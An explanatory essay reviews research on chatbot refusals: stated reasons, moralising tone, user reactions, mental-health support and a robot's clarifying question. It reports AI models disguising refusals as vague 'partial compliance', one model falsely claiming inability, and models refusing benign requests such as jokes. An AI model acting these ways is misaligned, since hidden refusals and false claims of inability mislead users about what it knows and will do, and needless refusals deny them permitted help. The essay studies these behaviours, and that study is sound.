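The models complied fully with 17% of the requests and partly with 4%. In another 2% of cases, the provider's safety filter blocked the reply. In the remaining 77%, the model replied but didn't do what the user asked. Of those replies, 70% gave an ethical reason, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited policy and 1% claimed the model was unable to help.

Few models are close to these averages. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals, while GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its own. The table shows percentages of each model's refusals with reasoning mode off. It omits inability as a reason, which never exceeded 4%.

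| Model | No reason | Policy | Ethics | Negative stance | Apology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 94 |
| GPT-5 | 23 | 3 | 73 | 55 | 40 |
| GPT-5.3 | 9 | 3 | 87 | 61 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1 | 6 | 89 | 88 | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 3 | 89 | 78 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 4 | 92 | 82 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 21 | 75 | 91 | 4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 10 | 13 | 77 | 78 | 25 |
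| Llama 3.1 8B | 77 | 3 | 21 | 11 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 68 | 12 | 18 | 10 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7 | 6 | 87 | 84 | 14 |
| Qwen3-32B | 18 | 6 | 75 | 72 | 61 |

GPT-4o and the two Llama models are the oldest in the group, and their bare refusals follow templates. About 72% of GPT-4o's bare refusals had the same wording, "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." Excluding these three models raises the share of ethical reasons from 70% to 84%. Keeping them but counting the four models with a reasoning mode once instead of twice, for a total of 12 models, lowers the share from 70% to 65%.

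These habits make the wording of any one refusal less informative to a reader. When GPT-4o gives no reason, it is using a stock phrase that shows nothing about how it assessed the particular request. An ethical reason from Claude Opus 4.6 may be just as uninformative if the model phrases its refusals in ethical terms regardless of the actual reason. The 92% figure is consistent with that, but it is also what we would expect if ethics were the actual reason for nearly all of these refusals.

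The models' percentages also aren't fully comparable because the models refused partly different requests. Llama 3.1 8B refused 183 of the 200, and Gemini 2.5 Pro only 110. The researchers chose requests that invite moral objections. *LLMs and the generation of “moderate speech”* (de Keulenaar, 2024), an earlier study of eight models, found that "risky" questions drew a fixed position, either a refusal or an argument against the harmful view, while merely controversial questions from Reddit drew stances that shifted between agnostic, diplomatic and academic. Ethical reasons may well be less common when a model declines a question that is only awkward or political.

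### Face, and what a refusal implies about the user

An ethical refusal can also convey a judgement of the user who asked. Li and colleagues analyse this using the concept of face, which they take from Goffman and the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson. A person's face is the self-image they claim in front of others. Positive face is the wish to have that image valued, and negative face is the wish to act without being imposed on. A refusal threatens both, since it rejects what the user hoped for and obstructs what they planned to do.

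Speakers can soften the threat by losing some face themselves. A shop assistant who says "I'm sorry, I'm hopeless with locks" takes on the embarrassment that "You shouldn't be asking that" would leave with the customer.

The models did little to soften their refusals. They refused explicitly in 90% of cases, gave an explanation before refusing in only 3%, and never hedged. They offered other help in 55% of refusals and supplied an alternative in 39%. In all but three models, more than half of refusals took a negative stance. Li and colleagues conclude that the models protect their own image as moral authorities at the expense of the user's image. That conclusion is an interpretation of the wording and does not establish that a model has an image to protect.

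A model can give an ethical reason for refusing without taking a negative stance. "I can't help with content that humiliates someone" gives a moral reason, while "your request is inappropriate" judges the request. GPT-5.3 gave ethical reasons in 87% of its refusals and took a negative stance in 61%, so at least a quarter of its refusals gave an ethical reason without a negative stance. Developers who want less moralising therefore don't have to train models to hide their reasons. Keeping the reasons might also suit users, since *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that they react worst to direct refusals.

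The models' replies about suicide and self-harm were more empathetic and less negative in stance than their replies about any other group of harms. But about 40% of these refusals still presented the act or the user's intention as wrong. Li and colleagues consider this risky because people in such distress are often ashamed already, and British clinical guidance recommends a non-judgemental attitude. However, the category contained only 15 requests, and the label for such judgements covers fairly mild wording. In one worked example, the coders applied it to a reply that called self-harm "a destructive behavior", which some users would probably read as concern. They also marked the reply as empathetic.

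An empathetic refusal can also imply a judgement of the user. When a user asked how to injure someone with a knife, Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused and urged the user to see a mental health professional if they were having thoughts of harming others. Li and colleagues argue that such replies treat the request as a symptom of a mental health problem, which may offend the user as much as open criticism.

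Users may also feel blamed when a refusal contains no moral language. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) interviewed six people who had used chatbots for emotional support and ten mental health professionals. The users often took a refusal as a sign of whether they had done something wrong. One recalled feeling shame both when the system called her topic inappropriate and when it wrote only "I can't talk about that". Another took blunt refusals to be a corporate message, which suggests she attributed them to the company. These interviews do cover how users interpreted refusals, but six volunteers can't show how common such interpretations are.

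### Apologies and moralising

Linguists had already noticed the moral tone. Zappavigna (2025), in *'I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that'*, analysed how the language of chatbot refusals expresses attitudes and positions the user. The refusals opened with an apology but then made the request a moral matter, advising users about what is "important" and "not appropriate". They treated users as people who were owed an apology but also needed correcting.

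Apologies have since almost disappeared from refusals at two of the largest developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. Their models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, and by early 2026 the rate was 0–4%. At OpenAI, it fell from 94% for GPT-4o to 40% for GPT-5 and 4% for GPT-5.3, while negative stance rose from 4% to 61%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 3, tested outside the main group of 16, was already strongly judgemental in 2024, so the loss of apologies is the clearer change there. Other developers don't fit the trend. The Llama 3.1 models, also from 2024, never apologised, and Qwen3-32B still apologised in 61% of its refusals.

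Li and colleagues don't know whether the developers intended the change. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz argue in *beyond bullshit* that chatbots are not the kind of agent that can apologise, so what they produce has only the form of an apology. If so, the change is welcome because a model that stops apologising no longer gives a false impression of regret. But "sorry" is also a conventional way of showing that the speaker doesn't hold a request against the person who made it. A user who gets an ethical reason without an apology has less reassurance that his request isn't held against him.

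### Why the stated reason need not be the cause

A policy may itself rest on ethical reasons. The retailer might have banned questions about locks to protect people's homes. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes refusals as embedding moral judgements that developers programmed into AI systems or that the systems learned. An assistant that cites its guidelines may therefore be passing on someone's moral decision. One that cites harm may be following the same rule, using words that its training attached to a forbidden subject.

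The results from reasoning mode also suggest that a model's decision and its explanation can vary separately. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B gave no reason in 9% of its refusals, down from 18%, and an ethical reason in 83%, up from 75%. Its refusal rate barely changed, falling from 63% to 61.5%. In GPT-5.3, reasoning instead raised the share of refusals without a reason from 9% to 15%. These figures are totals over all the requests, so they can't show what caused any particular refusal.

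Claims of inability can also be false. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025) describes a model that claimed to lack abilities in areas sensitive for its provider, although it had shown those abilities in related contexts. This was an exploratory study of a single case, so it shows at most that such claims occur.

The users Tang and colleagues interviewed nevertheless preferred refusals that point to the system's limits. One praised the companion app Replika for writing, "Sorry, I'm still learning how to talk about this topic." Such wording doesn't blame the user. But if the refusal comes from a rule, the wording also misleads her about what the system can do and hides that someone decided it should refuse.

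## How 480 people judged refusals when the asker's motive varied

*Let Them Down Easy!* tested how users react to different forms of refusal. In the experiment, 480 people in the United States rated 3,840 replies to requests with either a harmless or a harmful motive. Their ratings covered reactions such as satisfaction and frustration, and judgements such as whether a reply was ethically appropriate. They were not asked what the assistant values or whether it would refuse again, so the results are only indirect evidence of how people interpret refusals.

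### One question, two motives, five replies

The researchers chose questions that look innocent on their own and gave each one a harmless and a harmful motive. In one case, a participant asks a chatbot for classic jokes, either because she is a humorist collecting them for a coffee-table book or because she wants to rework them to offend particular people or groups.

GPT-4o drafted the questions and motives, and six annotators judged each pairing. The researchers kept 45 questions whose motives at least five annotators had classified as intended, and used 20 of them in the experiment. GPT-4o also wrote five replies to each question. It worked from the question alone, so participants with good and bad intentions received identical text.

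| Type of reply | Reply to the request for jokes |
|---|---|
| Direct refusal | "I'm not able to provide jokes right now." |
| Explained refusal | The chatbot can't share jokes because humour is subjective and might offend |
| Redirection | The chatbot can't share specific jokes but suggests classic comedy films or literature |
| Partial compliance | Humour is centuries old and often relies on wordplay, irony or a surprising punchline |
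| Full compliance | A joke about why scientists don't trust atoms |

The explained refusal in this example cites a possible harm. But the study grouped all explained refusals together, whether the reason was ethics, policy or inability, so its results can't show which kind of reason people prefer.

Each participant used four chatbots, which covered dangerous topics, offensive language, false information and privacy. They asked each chatbot two questions on subjects they had picked from a list, one with a harmless motive and one with a harmful motive. For one group of participants, the chatbots answered the harmless requests in full and refused the harmful ones. For the other group, the chatbots did the reverse. Everyone saw four full answers and four refusals, each of a different type, and the researchers rotated the types so that each appeared equally often with each subject.

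### What the ratings measured

After each reply, participants answered ten questions on seven-point scales. They rated how far the chatbot had complied and how far it should have complied, given the motive. They also rated how helpful, ethically appropriate and transparent the reply was, how satisfied, frustrated or disturbed it left them, and whether they would keep using the chatbot. Finally, they rated how well the reply matched their expectations about what information the chatbot should share and how much, which the study calls alignment.

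This rating was by far the best predictor of the others. It accounted for 73% of the variation in satisfaction, 68% in helpfulness, 61% in willingness to use the chatbot again, and between 35% and 39% in frustration, appropriateness and transparency. The asker's motive accounted for 2.3% of the variation in helpfulness and at most 0.1% in any of the others. The shares for different predictors overlap, so they can't be added together. For satisfaction, they sum to more than 100%.

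The researchers conclude that matching users' expectations matters much more than what users intend. However, each participant rated alignment (how well the reply matched their expectations) and satisfaction moments apart, and someone pleased with a reply will probably also say it matched their expectations. The two ratings correlated at 0.85. Alignment also correlated at 0.81 with how far participants thought the chatbot had complied, but at only 0.36 with how far they thought it should have complied. The alignment rating may therefore reflect how much help people received more than whether the reply met a standard they already held.

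*Let Them Down Easy!* also uses "guardrail alignment" to mean whether the researchers had a participant's chatbots refuse the harmful requests or the harmless ones. This had little effect on its own, accounting for 1.3% of the variation in ethical appropriateness and almost none in perceived compliance.

### How the five replies compared

The published regression coefficients yield these average ratings, on scales from 1 to 7:

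| Type of reply | Helpful | Satisfied | Appropriate | Transparent | Frustrated | Disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.38 | 5.52 | 5.96 | 5.35 | 2.30 | 1.88 |
| Partial compliance | 3.96 | 4.11 | 5.34 | 4.41 | 3.41 | 2.14 |
| Explained refusal | 2.30 | 2.84 | 4.51 | 4.25 | 4.61 | 3.08 |
| Redirection | 2.59 | 2.78 | 4.25 | 3.58 | 4.57 | 2.98 |
| Direct refusal | 1.70 | 2.07 | 3.60 | 2.72 | 5.15 | 3.46 |

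The paper's main result is that partial compliance cut negative reactions by more than half compared with direct refusal. The researchers measured this cut relative to full compliance. Direct refusal raised frustration 2.85 points above the full-compliance level, while partial compliance raised it 1.11 points, or 61% less. Frustration itself was about a third lower with partial compliance, at 3.41 compared with 5.15 for direct refusal.

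Partial compliance probably did better than direct refusal mainly because it looked more helpful. Participants rated it 1.34 points below full compliance for how far the chatbot had complied, and rated direct refusal 4.18 points below. Their satisfaction fell by similar amounts, 1.41 and 3.45 points. If participants had appreciated partial compliance as a tactful way of saying no, their satisfaction should have fallen less than expected from the missing help, but it didn't.

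Giving reasons also helped. Explained refusals were hardly more useful than direct ones, but participants found them 1.5 points more transparent and 0.9 points more appropriate. Participants also found them slightly less disturbing when asked whether the way the chatbot handled the request bothered, hurt or distressed them. This is some evidence against the worry that giving a reason usually makes a refusal more insulting, but it is weak because participants were defending requests that the researchers had assigned to them.

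### Why the motive seems not to matter

A harmful motive, such as planning to insult people, makes refusing look more appropriate and complying look less appropriate than a harmless motive, such as a humorist's. Averaging over both kinds of reply cancels much of this difference, which is part of the reason the motive's overall effect is small.

When the motive was harmful, participants rated direct refusals about 1.1 points higher for ethical appropriateness, explained refusals about 0.6 points higher, and full compliance about 0.3 points lower. These figures are sums of coefficients from the paper's more detailed regression. Participants therefore seem to have believed that a chatbot should be more willing to refuse people who mean harm.

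The researchers read the same regression differently. They report that people with harmful motives reacted more negatively to refusals than people with harmless ones, based on the separate coefficients for each combination of reply and motive. But those coefficients can't be estimated separately, because the motive and the reply together determine the participant's group, which the regression also includes as a predictor. Only the totals have a definite meaning, and by that measure people with a harmful motive were about 0.7 points *more* satisfied with a direct refusal than people with a harmless one, and about equally satisfied with partial compliance.

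These totals come from different people, so another explanation is possible. Participants whose harmless requests were refused also saw the same chatbots help with harmful ones. They may have rated the refusals lower because the chatbots seemed to be refusing the wrong requests.

The motives were also fictional. Someone pretending to plan a Ponzi scheme loses nothing when a chatbot refuses, and may judge the refusal as an onlooker would. A real fraudster would probably judge it more harshly. The customer locked out of his own shed, knowing he has done nothing wrong, might take a refusal more personally than a participant assigned the role of a humorist. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't check whether participants stayed in their roles.

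The type of reply accounted for 22% of the variation in ratings of ethical appropriateness, and the motive for almost none. The paper also argues from this that chatbots' behaviour shapes what users think chatbots should do, but that doesn't follow. Participants rated the reply in front of them, and people with fixed standards would still rate different replies differently. To show that a refusal changes someone's standards, researchers would have to ask about those standards before and after it.

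### Whether partial compliance misleads users

The researchers told GPT-4o to make these replies "deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete" and not to mention refusing or any limits on the answer. They write that this strategy creates "an illusion of compliance". A user who takes such a reply for a full answer will misjudge what the assistant knows and what it will do if she asks again.

The transparency ratings suggest that partial compliance at least partly deceived participants. They rated it 4.41 for seeming transparent about what to disclose, compared with 4.25 for refusals that openly said no and gave a reason. The difference is small, but partial compliance is the only one of the four refusal types designed to hide that it is a refusal. Participants could rate only how transparent a reply seemed, so an omission they didn't notice would not lower their rating.

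Participants noticed that partial compliance gave them an incomplete answer, since they marked it down for how far the chatbot had complied. But they would presumably also mark down a chatbot that misunderstood the question or knew little about the subject. The survey didn't ask whether the chatbot had refused or whether it could have said more. Participants also saw three other kinds of refusal in the same session, which may have made them more suspicious than an ordinary user.

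Suppose the retailer's assistant answers the padlock question with a paragraph on lock quality. The customer can't easily tell whether a rule caused the reply. For illustration, say he thinks one in five such assistants has a rule against discussing how to open locks. An assistant with the rule always either refuses openly or answers vaguely, depending on its design. An assistant without the rule refuses by mistake 5% of the time and answers vaguely 30% of the time, because chatbots often speak in generalities. By Bayes' rule, an open refusal would raise his estimate of the chance of a rule from 20% to 83%, but a vague answer would raise it only to 45%. After the vague answer, he is more likely to rephrase the question and less likely to call a locksmith.

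The customer also infers nothing about the assistant's values from a reply he doesn't recognise as a refusal. That may be part of the appeal of such replies, since they don't make the assistant seem disapproving. But if he later discovers that it left something out, he has a new reason to doubt its other answers, including the complete ones.

The researchers argue that partial compliance respects users' autonomy while withholding the dangerous detail, which makes it suitable when an assistant can't tell what someone intends. They also note that people use vagueness to be polite and avoid straining a relationship. But a colleague who answers an awkward request vaguely usually expects the other person to understand that they are declining, while a chatbot's user may not realise that the assistant has declined anything.

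The published version adds the caveats that the study gives no precise guidance on what to share or withhold, and that a partial answer might still contain harmful information or make a harmful aim seem legitimate. It doesn't list the risk of misleading a user who meant no harm.

Adding a sentence such as "I've left out the steps for opening it" would remove most of the deception. The experiment can't show how much goodwill the assistant would lose by saying so. Redirection, in which the assistant admits to refusing, scored 1.3 points lower on satisfaction than partial compliance, but it also gave people less information about what they had asked. The humorist, for instance, got a suggestion to watch films instead of a remark about how jokes work. A fairer test would be to give people the same partial answer with and without the admission, then ask them whether the assistant could have told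 them more.

The nine models the researchers tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used partial compliance less often than other kinds of refusal. Reward models, which score a model's replies during training, often ranked partial compliance last among the refusals, which the researchers think partly explains why it is rare. GPT-4o sorted the replies and had the same difficulty as a user, because the text alone doesn't show whether an answer is vague on purpose.

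### Reactions to refusals of people's own requests

*Let Them Down Easy!* adapted its direct, explained and redirecting refusals from an earlier study of how people perceive refusals, *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024), which didn't vary the asker's motive. The later paper cites that study as evidence that refusals without a reason are especially frustrating, which fits the ratings above. It also uses the earlier study's definitions of helpfulness and frustration. Both measure how a refusal affects the user, so a frustration rating doesn't show what, if anything, the user believes about the assistant's values.

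*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) studied people who asked their own questions. On the website Chatbot Arena, a user types a request, reads replies from two models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Pasch analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, each based on a single request. He labelled 3,500 replies by hand and used them to train a classifier to label the rest. The classifier agreed with his labels 88% of the time on replies not used in training.

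The classifier separated refusals made for ethical reasons from those made for technical reasons, such as having no access to current prices. It also picked out disclaimers, where the model mentions an ethical concern or a limitation but still attempts the task.

| Type of reply | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against a normal reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
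| Technical disclaimer | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Differences between models explain little of this gap. After controlling for which models were competing and for the length and relevance of their replies, Pasch found that an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points and a technical one by 21. He suggests that users may find ethical refusals patronising because they feel judged.

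The results for disclaimers suggest that moral language isn't the main reason voters dislike refusals. When a model raised an ethical concern but helped anyway, its chance of winning fell by only 7 points, compared with 10 for a technical disclaimer. Voters seem to tolerate a moral remark as long as they also get an answer. This result comes closer to separating dislike of a moral stance from dislike of going without help than anything in the 480-person experiment, but it doesn't show what voters thought the assistant believed.

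Many of the "ethical" refusals may also have contained no moral language. In Pasch's example, a chatbot answers a question about hacking a computer with "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that request." He infers the ethical motive from the question's subject, whereas Li and colleagues would classify the reply as a refusal that gives no reason.

The competing reply could also explain part of the gap. When one model says it can't look up today's gold price, a rival that gives a figure may have made it up, so a careful user might prefer the refusal. When one model declines to write a crude joke, its rival may give the user what they wanted. Ethical refusals could therefore lose more often even if they offend users no more than refusals based on inability.

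Users were somewhat more accepting of refusals when a request was plainly harmful. Ethical refusals won 11% of comparisons when OpenAI's moderation tool flagged the request and 7% when it didn't. They won 15% when the tool flagged the request as illicit. Participants in the experiment also found refusals more appropriate when the motive was harmful. But the tool flagged only 30% of the requests that drew ethical refusals. The others included requests involving light-hearted jokes and cheating in video games.

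Ethical refusals that were one standard deviation longer also had a 9-point higher chance of winning, perhaps because longer refusals give reasons or suggest alternatives. Pasch acknowledges that votes don't show why users preferred a reply. Someone who votes against a refusal to write a crude joke may think the assistant is prudish or its developer is nervous about bad publicity, or may just have wanted the joke.

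## How refusals are read over a longer exchange

Someone who spends an hour with an assistant sees a refusal alongside many other replies, and ratings of single replies leave out that context. They might think the assistant is careful if it refuses once in a run of good answers, but that it knows little if it refuses several times. If the assistant has been warm and attentive for weeks, the same refusal might feel like a rejection.

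### Eighteen questions and up to four refusals

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how the number of refusals affects people's judgements. The 599 participants, all in the United States, each saw 18 questions and an AI system's replies. The researchers had prepared the replies in advance but displayed them as if the system were typing.

The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test of whether language models repeat popular misconceptions. They included what happens if you swallow gum and whether tap water is safe to drink. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a true and a false answer to each. For example, the true answer on whether American lawyers may lie for a client is no, and the false one is that they may exaggerate if it helps the case.

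One group saw no refusals, two groups saw two, and two groups saw four. Each refusal said that the system was unable to answer the question. In one of the two-refusal groups and one of the four-refusal groups, it also gave a reason, either too little relevant information or conflicting information. Half of the remaining replies were true and half were false. Participants rated their satisfaction with every reply and the accuracy of every answer on scales from 1 to 5:

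| Group | Satisfaction: true answers | Satisfaction: false answers | Satisfaction: refusals | Accuracy: true answers | Accuracy: false answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 3.78 | 2.97 | – | 3.98 | 3.06 |
| Two, no reason | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 | 3.86 | 3.06 |
| Two, with a reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 | 3.89 | 3.05 |
| Four, no reason | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 | 3.92 | 3.11 |
| Four, with a reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 | 3.91 | 3.16 |

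Participants preferred true answers to false ones, and false answers to refusals. They rated the false answers about 0.8 points less accurate than the true ones, so they had some sense that these were wrong. Even so, they were at least a point more satisfied with false answers than with refusals. The survey asked how satisfied they were with "the AI's answer", and this wording probably lowered the ratings of replies that contained no answer.

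Developers often train models on people's preferences between replies. Nahar and colleagues imagine a user who asks for the capital of Pennsylvania in 1850 and gets either the wrong city or an admission that the model isn't confident enough to answer. If users prefer the wrong city, even when they doubt it, the model learns to guess.

Giving reasons raised satisfaction with refusals by 0.68 points when participants saw two refusals. When they saw four, the increase was only 0.18 points, which could be due to chance. The researchers conclude that an explanation can make an occasional refusal more acceptable but can't make up for frequent ones. However, participants who saw four explained refusals read the same two reasons twice, word for word. A repeated reason may start to look like a stock phrase, in which case more specific explanations might continue to help.

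### Why refusing didn't make the other answers more credible

Suppose the retailer's assistant says it can't tell whether one padlock will survive a hard frost, then says that another is rustproof. If the customer takes the refusal as a sign that the assistant answers only when it has good grounds, he should trust the second reply more.

Participants in the experiment rated true answers no more accurate when they came from a system that sometimes refused, and their accuracy ratings for false answers didn't reliably differ either. They also didn't think such a system was more confident when it answered. But they took a refusal as a sign that the system was uncertain about that question, rating its confidence about 46 points lower for refusals than for answers on a scale from 0 to 100.

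On this evidence, users dislike refusals and don't trust an assistant's answers more because of them, so a developer who trains an assistant to admit ignorance may not gain the trust they hoped for. Users might never notice that an assistant reliably avoids guessing. Nahar and colleagues suggest that specialised systems which answer only above some level of confidence should tell users so, rather than leave them to infer it. They didn't test whether users would believe such a statement.

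But the systems in the experiment weren't careful. A careful assistant that would get nine of 18 questions wrong might decline to answer four of those nine. Nine of its 14 answers would then be right, or 64% instead of 50%. In the experiment, refusals replaced true and false answers in equal numbers, so half of the answers were false in every group. Participants who gave the refusing systems no extra credit were therefore right. Some may have begun to take the refusals as a sign of care, then changed their minds when the same system told them something they knew was false.

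The random order of the replies also weakens the test. On average, participants in the two-refusal groups rated a third of the answers before they had seen any refusal, and those in the four-refusal groups rated a fifth. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't examine whether a refusal changed how people rated the answers that followed it.

Outside the laboratory, some people value an admission of ignorance. *Learning from AVA* (2026) reports on an assistant for policy and development research that says "I don't know" when it reaches the limits of its evidence. One user found that reply "very useful", and others took it as a cue to reword the question. Another said they would switch to Google if it kept happening. These comments don't show how many users appreciate such refusals, or whether those who do trust the tool's other answers more as a result.

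### Failure, integrity and the wish for a definite answer

At the end of the experiment, participants rated their agreement with nine statements about AI refusals in general. Average agreement was 2.99 for seeing refusal as a sign of failure and 3.03 for seeing it as a sign of integrity, both almost exactly at the midpoint of the scale. Individual scores varied widely, so many people leaned one way or the other.

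Participants also rated the statement that it is more ethical for an AI system to refuse than to risk providing false information. The average was 4.12, but Nahar and colleagues label the item as reverse-coded without saying whether they reversed the scores before averaging them, so the figure could mean strong agreement or strong disagreement. (The integrity item has the same label, but its average is near the midpoint either way.) Agreement seems more likely, since few people would say that risking a falsehood is more ethical. If so, participants approved in principle of refusing, the behaviour they had just rated lowest.

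Participants' low ratings of individual refusals didn't carry over to the system as a whole. They also rated how well adjectives such as "competent", "trustworthy" and "likable" described the system, and whether they intended to use it in future, and the combined scores didn't differ reliably between groups. Four refusals in 18 replies therefore didn't make the system look incompetent, and two didn't make it look careful.

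People with a high need for cognitive closure, meaning a preference for definite answers and a dislike of ambiguity, were an exception. The researchers measured this need with statements such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain." Among people one standard deviation above the average, the system that never refused scored 0.41 points higher overall than the systems that did. Among people one standard deviation below the average, it scored 0.24 points lower, though this difference could be due to chance.

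People with a high need for closure were also worse at telling true answers from false ones, rating the true ones 0.72 points more accurate, compared with 0.93 points for people with a low need. An assistant that guessed more often to please them would therefore mislead the users least likely to notice its errors. Yet they weren't especially dissatisfied with individual refusals. The gap between their satisfaction with answers and with refusals was almost the same as everyone else's.

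All of these refusals concerned missing knowledge, and the researchers had excluded polarising subjects, so the results can't simply be extended to moral refusals. An assistant that says it would be wrong to explain how to open a padlock implies that it could explain, so the customer learns little about how accurate its other answers are. Repeated refusals may also be read differently. An assistant that can't answer questions about gum, tap water and lawyers may seem ignorant, but one that declines four questions about locks seems to be following a rule or a principle. *As an AI Language Model I Cannot*, the earlier work on styles of refusal, examined technical limits and policy restrictions in separate studies. Testing whether people take moral refusals as a sign of care would require an experiment on those refusals.

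### When a supportive chatbot refuses

Users form expectations during a conversation about their troubles that they don't form over 18 unrelated questions. *Beyond the Single Turn*, the interview study in which users often took refusals as a sign of wrongdoing, divides the experience of a refusal into five phases: the user's expectations, what triggers the refusal, its wording, any referral to other help, and the aftermath.

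The researchers surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 professionals, such as therapists and peer support workers. Only 13 of the users had experienced a refusal. Both groups also rated written cases on a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Professionals' ratings averaged 4.07 and users' averaged 3.64, both close to the neutral score of 4. The cases came from news reports and Reddit posts, which mostly described bad experiences. In later interviews, six users described refusals they had experienced, and ten professionals discussed cases from the survey.

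One man had read newspaper articles about people who talk to AI characters, and his friends had told him about their "wonderful conversations" with ChatGPT. He came to think of it as a friend. When it refused to discuss something, he was angry: "You're my friend, you're supposed to talk to me about everything."

Another man saw the chatbot as a tool but still felt "kind of betrayed" when it wouldn't help him in an online conflict. He knew it was "just the machine with safety protocols", yet he felt that "you're on my side, you should be helping me". He seems to have accepted that a refusal caused by these protocols didn't mean the chatbot had turned against him, but to have felt no less betrayed. An explanation can therefore remove a user's reason to think the assistant has turned against them without removing the hurt.

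The professionals worried that nobody has defined what a chatbot is to its users. One pointed out that the boundaries between therapists and patients developed over time, after some professionals had abused patients. She said a chatbot can be a user's romantic partner, doctor and financial adviser, and she thought it was dangerous to expect it to be all of these. Both groups wanted chatbots to explain their limits before users came to rely on them. One professional compared this to telling new patients that she must act if she fears they will kill themselves. Users who know in advance which subjects will bring a standard reply have less reason to take it personally.

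Users felt that the chatbot had misunderstood them in many of the refusals. A man in his late sixties or older told a chatbot that alcohol tired him more than it used to, and it answered that it couldn't give medical advice. He had found it easier to be honest with a chatbot because he didn't worry about being judged. After that answer, he wondered what the system would do with what he had told it, because "they don't seem to be on your side anymore".

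A woman who used ChatGPT partly as a spiritual guide was thinking about ritual uses of a prayer when the chatbot told her it couldn't break curses for her. She found such replies insulting and blamed "Western normative frameworks" in AI systems. Most of the users' complaints are about how the chatbot treated them, but she also drew a conclusion about the values behind the refusal.

In one case, someone asks a chatbot where to find methamphetamine. A therapist discussing it understood why the chatbot had disengaged, but in her own practice she would ask, "what are you seeking from this?" Users also wanted the chatbot to check what they meant before refusing. That would let them correct a misreading before they had to interpret a refusal based on it.

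The users distinguished open refusals from "soft" ones, which steer the conversation elsewhere. One woman thought soft refusals might feel gentler to newcomers, but she had learned to recognise the stock phrases and preferred open refusals because "you know when it's happening". She called soft refusals camouflage that "pollutes the voice of the thing that's supposed to support you". Participants in *Let Them Down Easy!* preferred partial compliance to other refusals, but they saw each reply only once. Regular users may learn, as she did, to spot evasive replies that newcomers miss.

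The voice of a refusal also affects whom users hold responsible for it. Another woman noticed that open refusals sounded "clearly different from the main system", which helps explain why she attributed them to the company. This is harder to do when a soft refusal comes in the chatbot's usual voice. Developers might therefore protect users' trust in the chatbot by marking refusals as the company's rules. But this would also encourage users to think of the chatbot as a friend with an interfering employer, although the same company trains it both to be warm and to refuse.

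After a warm exchange, even a neutral refusal can seem like a withdrawal of affection. The man who thought of ChatGPT as a friend said that when it stopped talking to him, "I felt like I was losing a friend". One therapist expected someone already hopeless to conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me". *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) similarly warns that an abrupt refusal meant to prevent physical harm can cause psychological harm. The users attributed their anger to what the chatbot had been to them before, but the interviews don't prove that earlier warmth causes these reactions, since nobody compared the same refusal after a warm conversation and a cold one.

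Many refusals end by telling the user to seek professional help. The man who had mentioned alcohol felt "infantilized" because he already knew he could see a doctor. A woman with a disability was wary of 988, the American crisis line, because it had once checked her location and a call can bring the police to someone's door. The man who had felt he was losing a friend later decided that ChatGPT had been right to send him for help, but he lives ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre.

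Most professionals still favoured referral. One cited "do no harm", arguing that nobody can predict how a distressed user will interpret a chatbot's words, so deferring to a human is safest. Another said that a chatbot can't observe someone's mood as a person in the room can. They recognised the drawback, and one said that a bare crisis number might make people feel that the AI was "hanging up on them". She suggested offering a choice of services, to remind users that they can still decide for themselves.

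The professionals also noticed that a chatbot cannot repair the relationship after a refusal. One described clients who felt betrayed when a professional reported their suicidal plans, and who said they would never confide again. A professional can hope to rebuild that trust through their human relationship with the client. The users had to make sense of the refusal on their own. One came to believe that ChatGPT "did it for a reason" and felt better. The man who had wanted help with an online conflict also accepted that the machine was trying to be safe, "but I still felt like nobody could help me". The woman who had asked about prayer switched to Gemini.

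## A robot asks which computer to knock over

An assistant can also imply that it will help by failing to refuse. Suppose a visitor to the hardware retailer's site asks how to open the padlock on his neighbour's shed, and the assistant replies, "Is it a combination lock or one with a key?" The visitor will probably expect instructions once he answers, even though the assistant hasn't agreed to give any.

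In *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms* (2019), Jackson and Williams tested how people interpret a robot's clarifying question. A person tells the robot to knock over "the computer" in a room that has two, and the robot asks which one. Unlike the studies of satisfaction with refusals, this study measured what people concluded about the robot's moral views. It also measured whether people's own views changed.

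### Why the question implies willingness

Jackson and Williams explain the implication with Grice's maxims in a later paper, *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020). A robot that would refuse either way has no use for the answer, since it will refuse whichever computer the person names. Its question is therefore irrelevant to what happens next, which violates the maxim of Relation, and asks for more information than the exchange requires, which violates Quantity. A listener who assumes that the robot is cooperative will look for an interpretation on which the answer matters. The obvious one is that the robot is willing to knock over at least one of the computers. (Asking "Whose shed is it?" implies less, because the answer could decide whether helping is right.)

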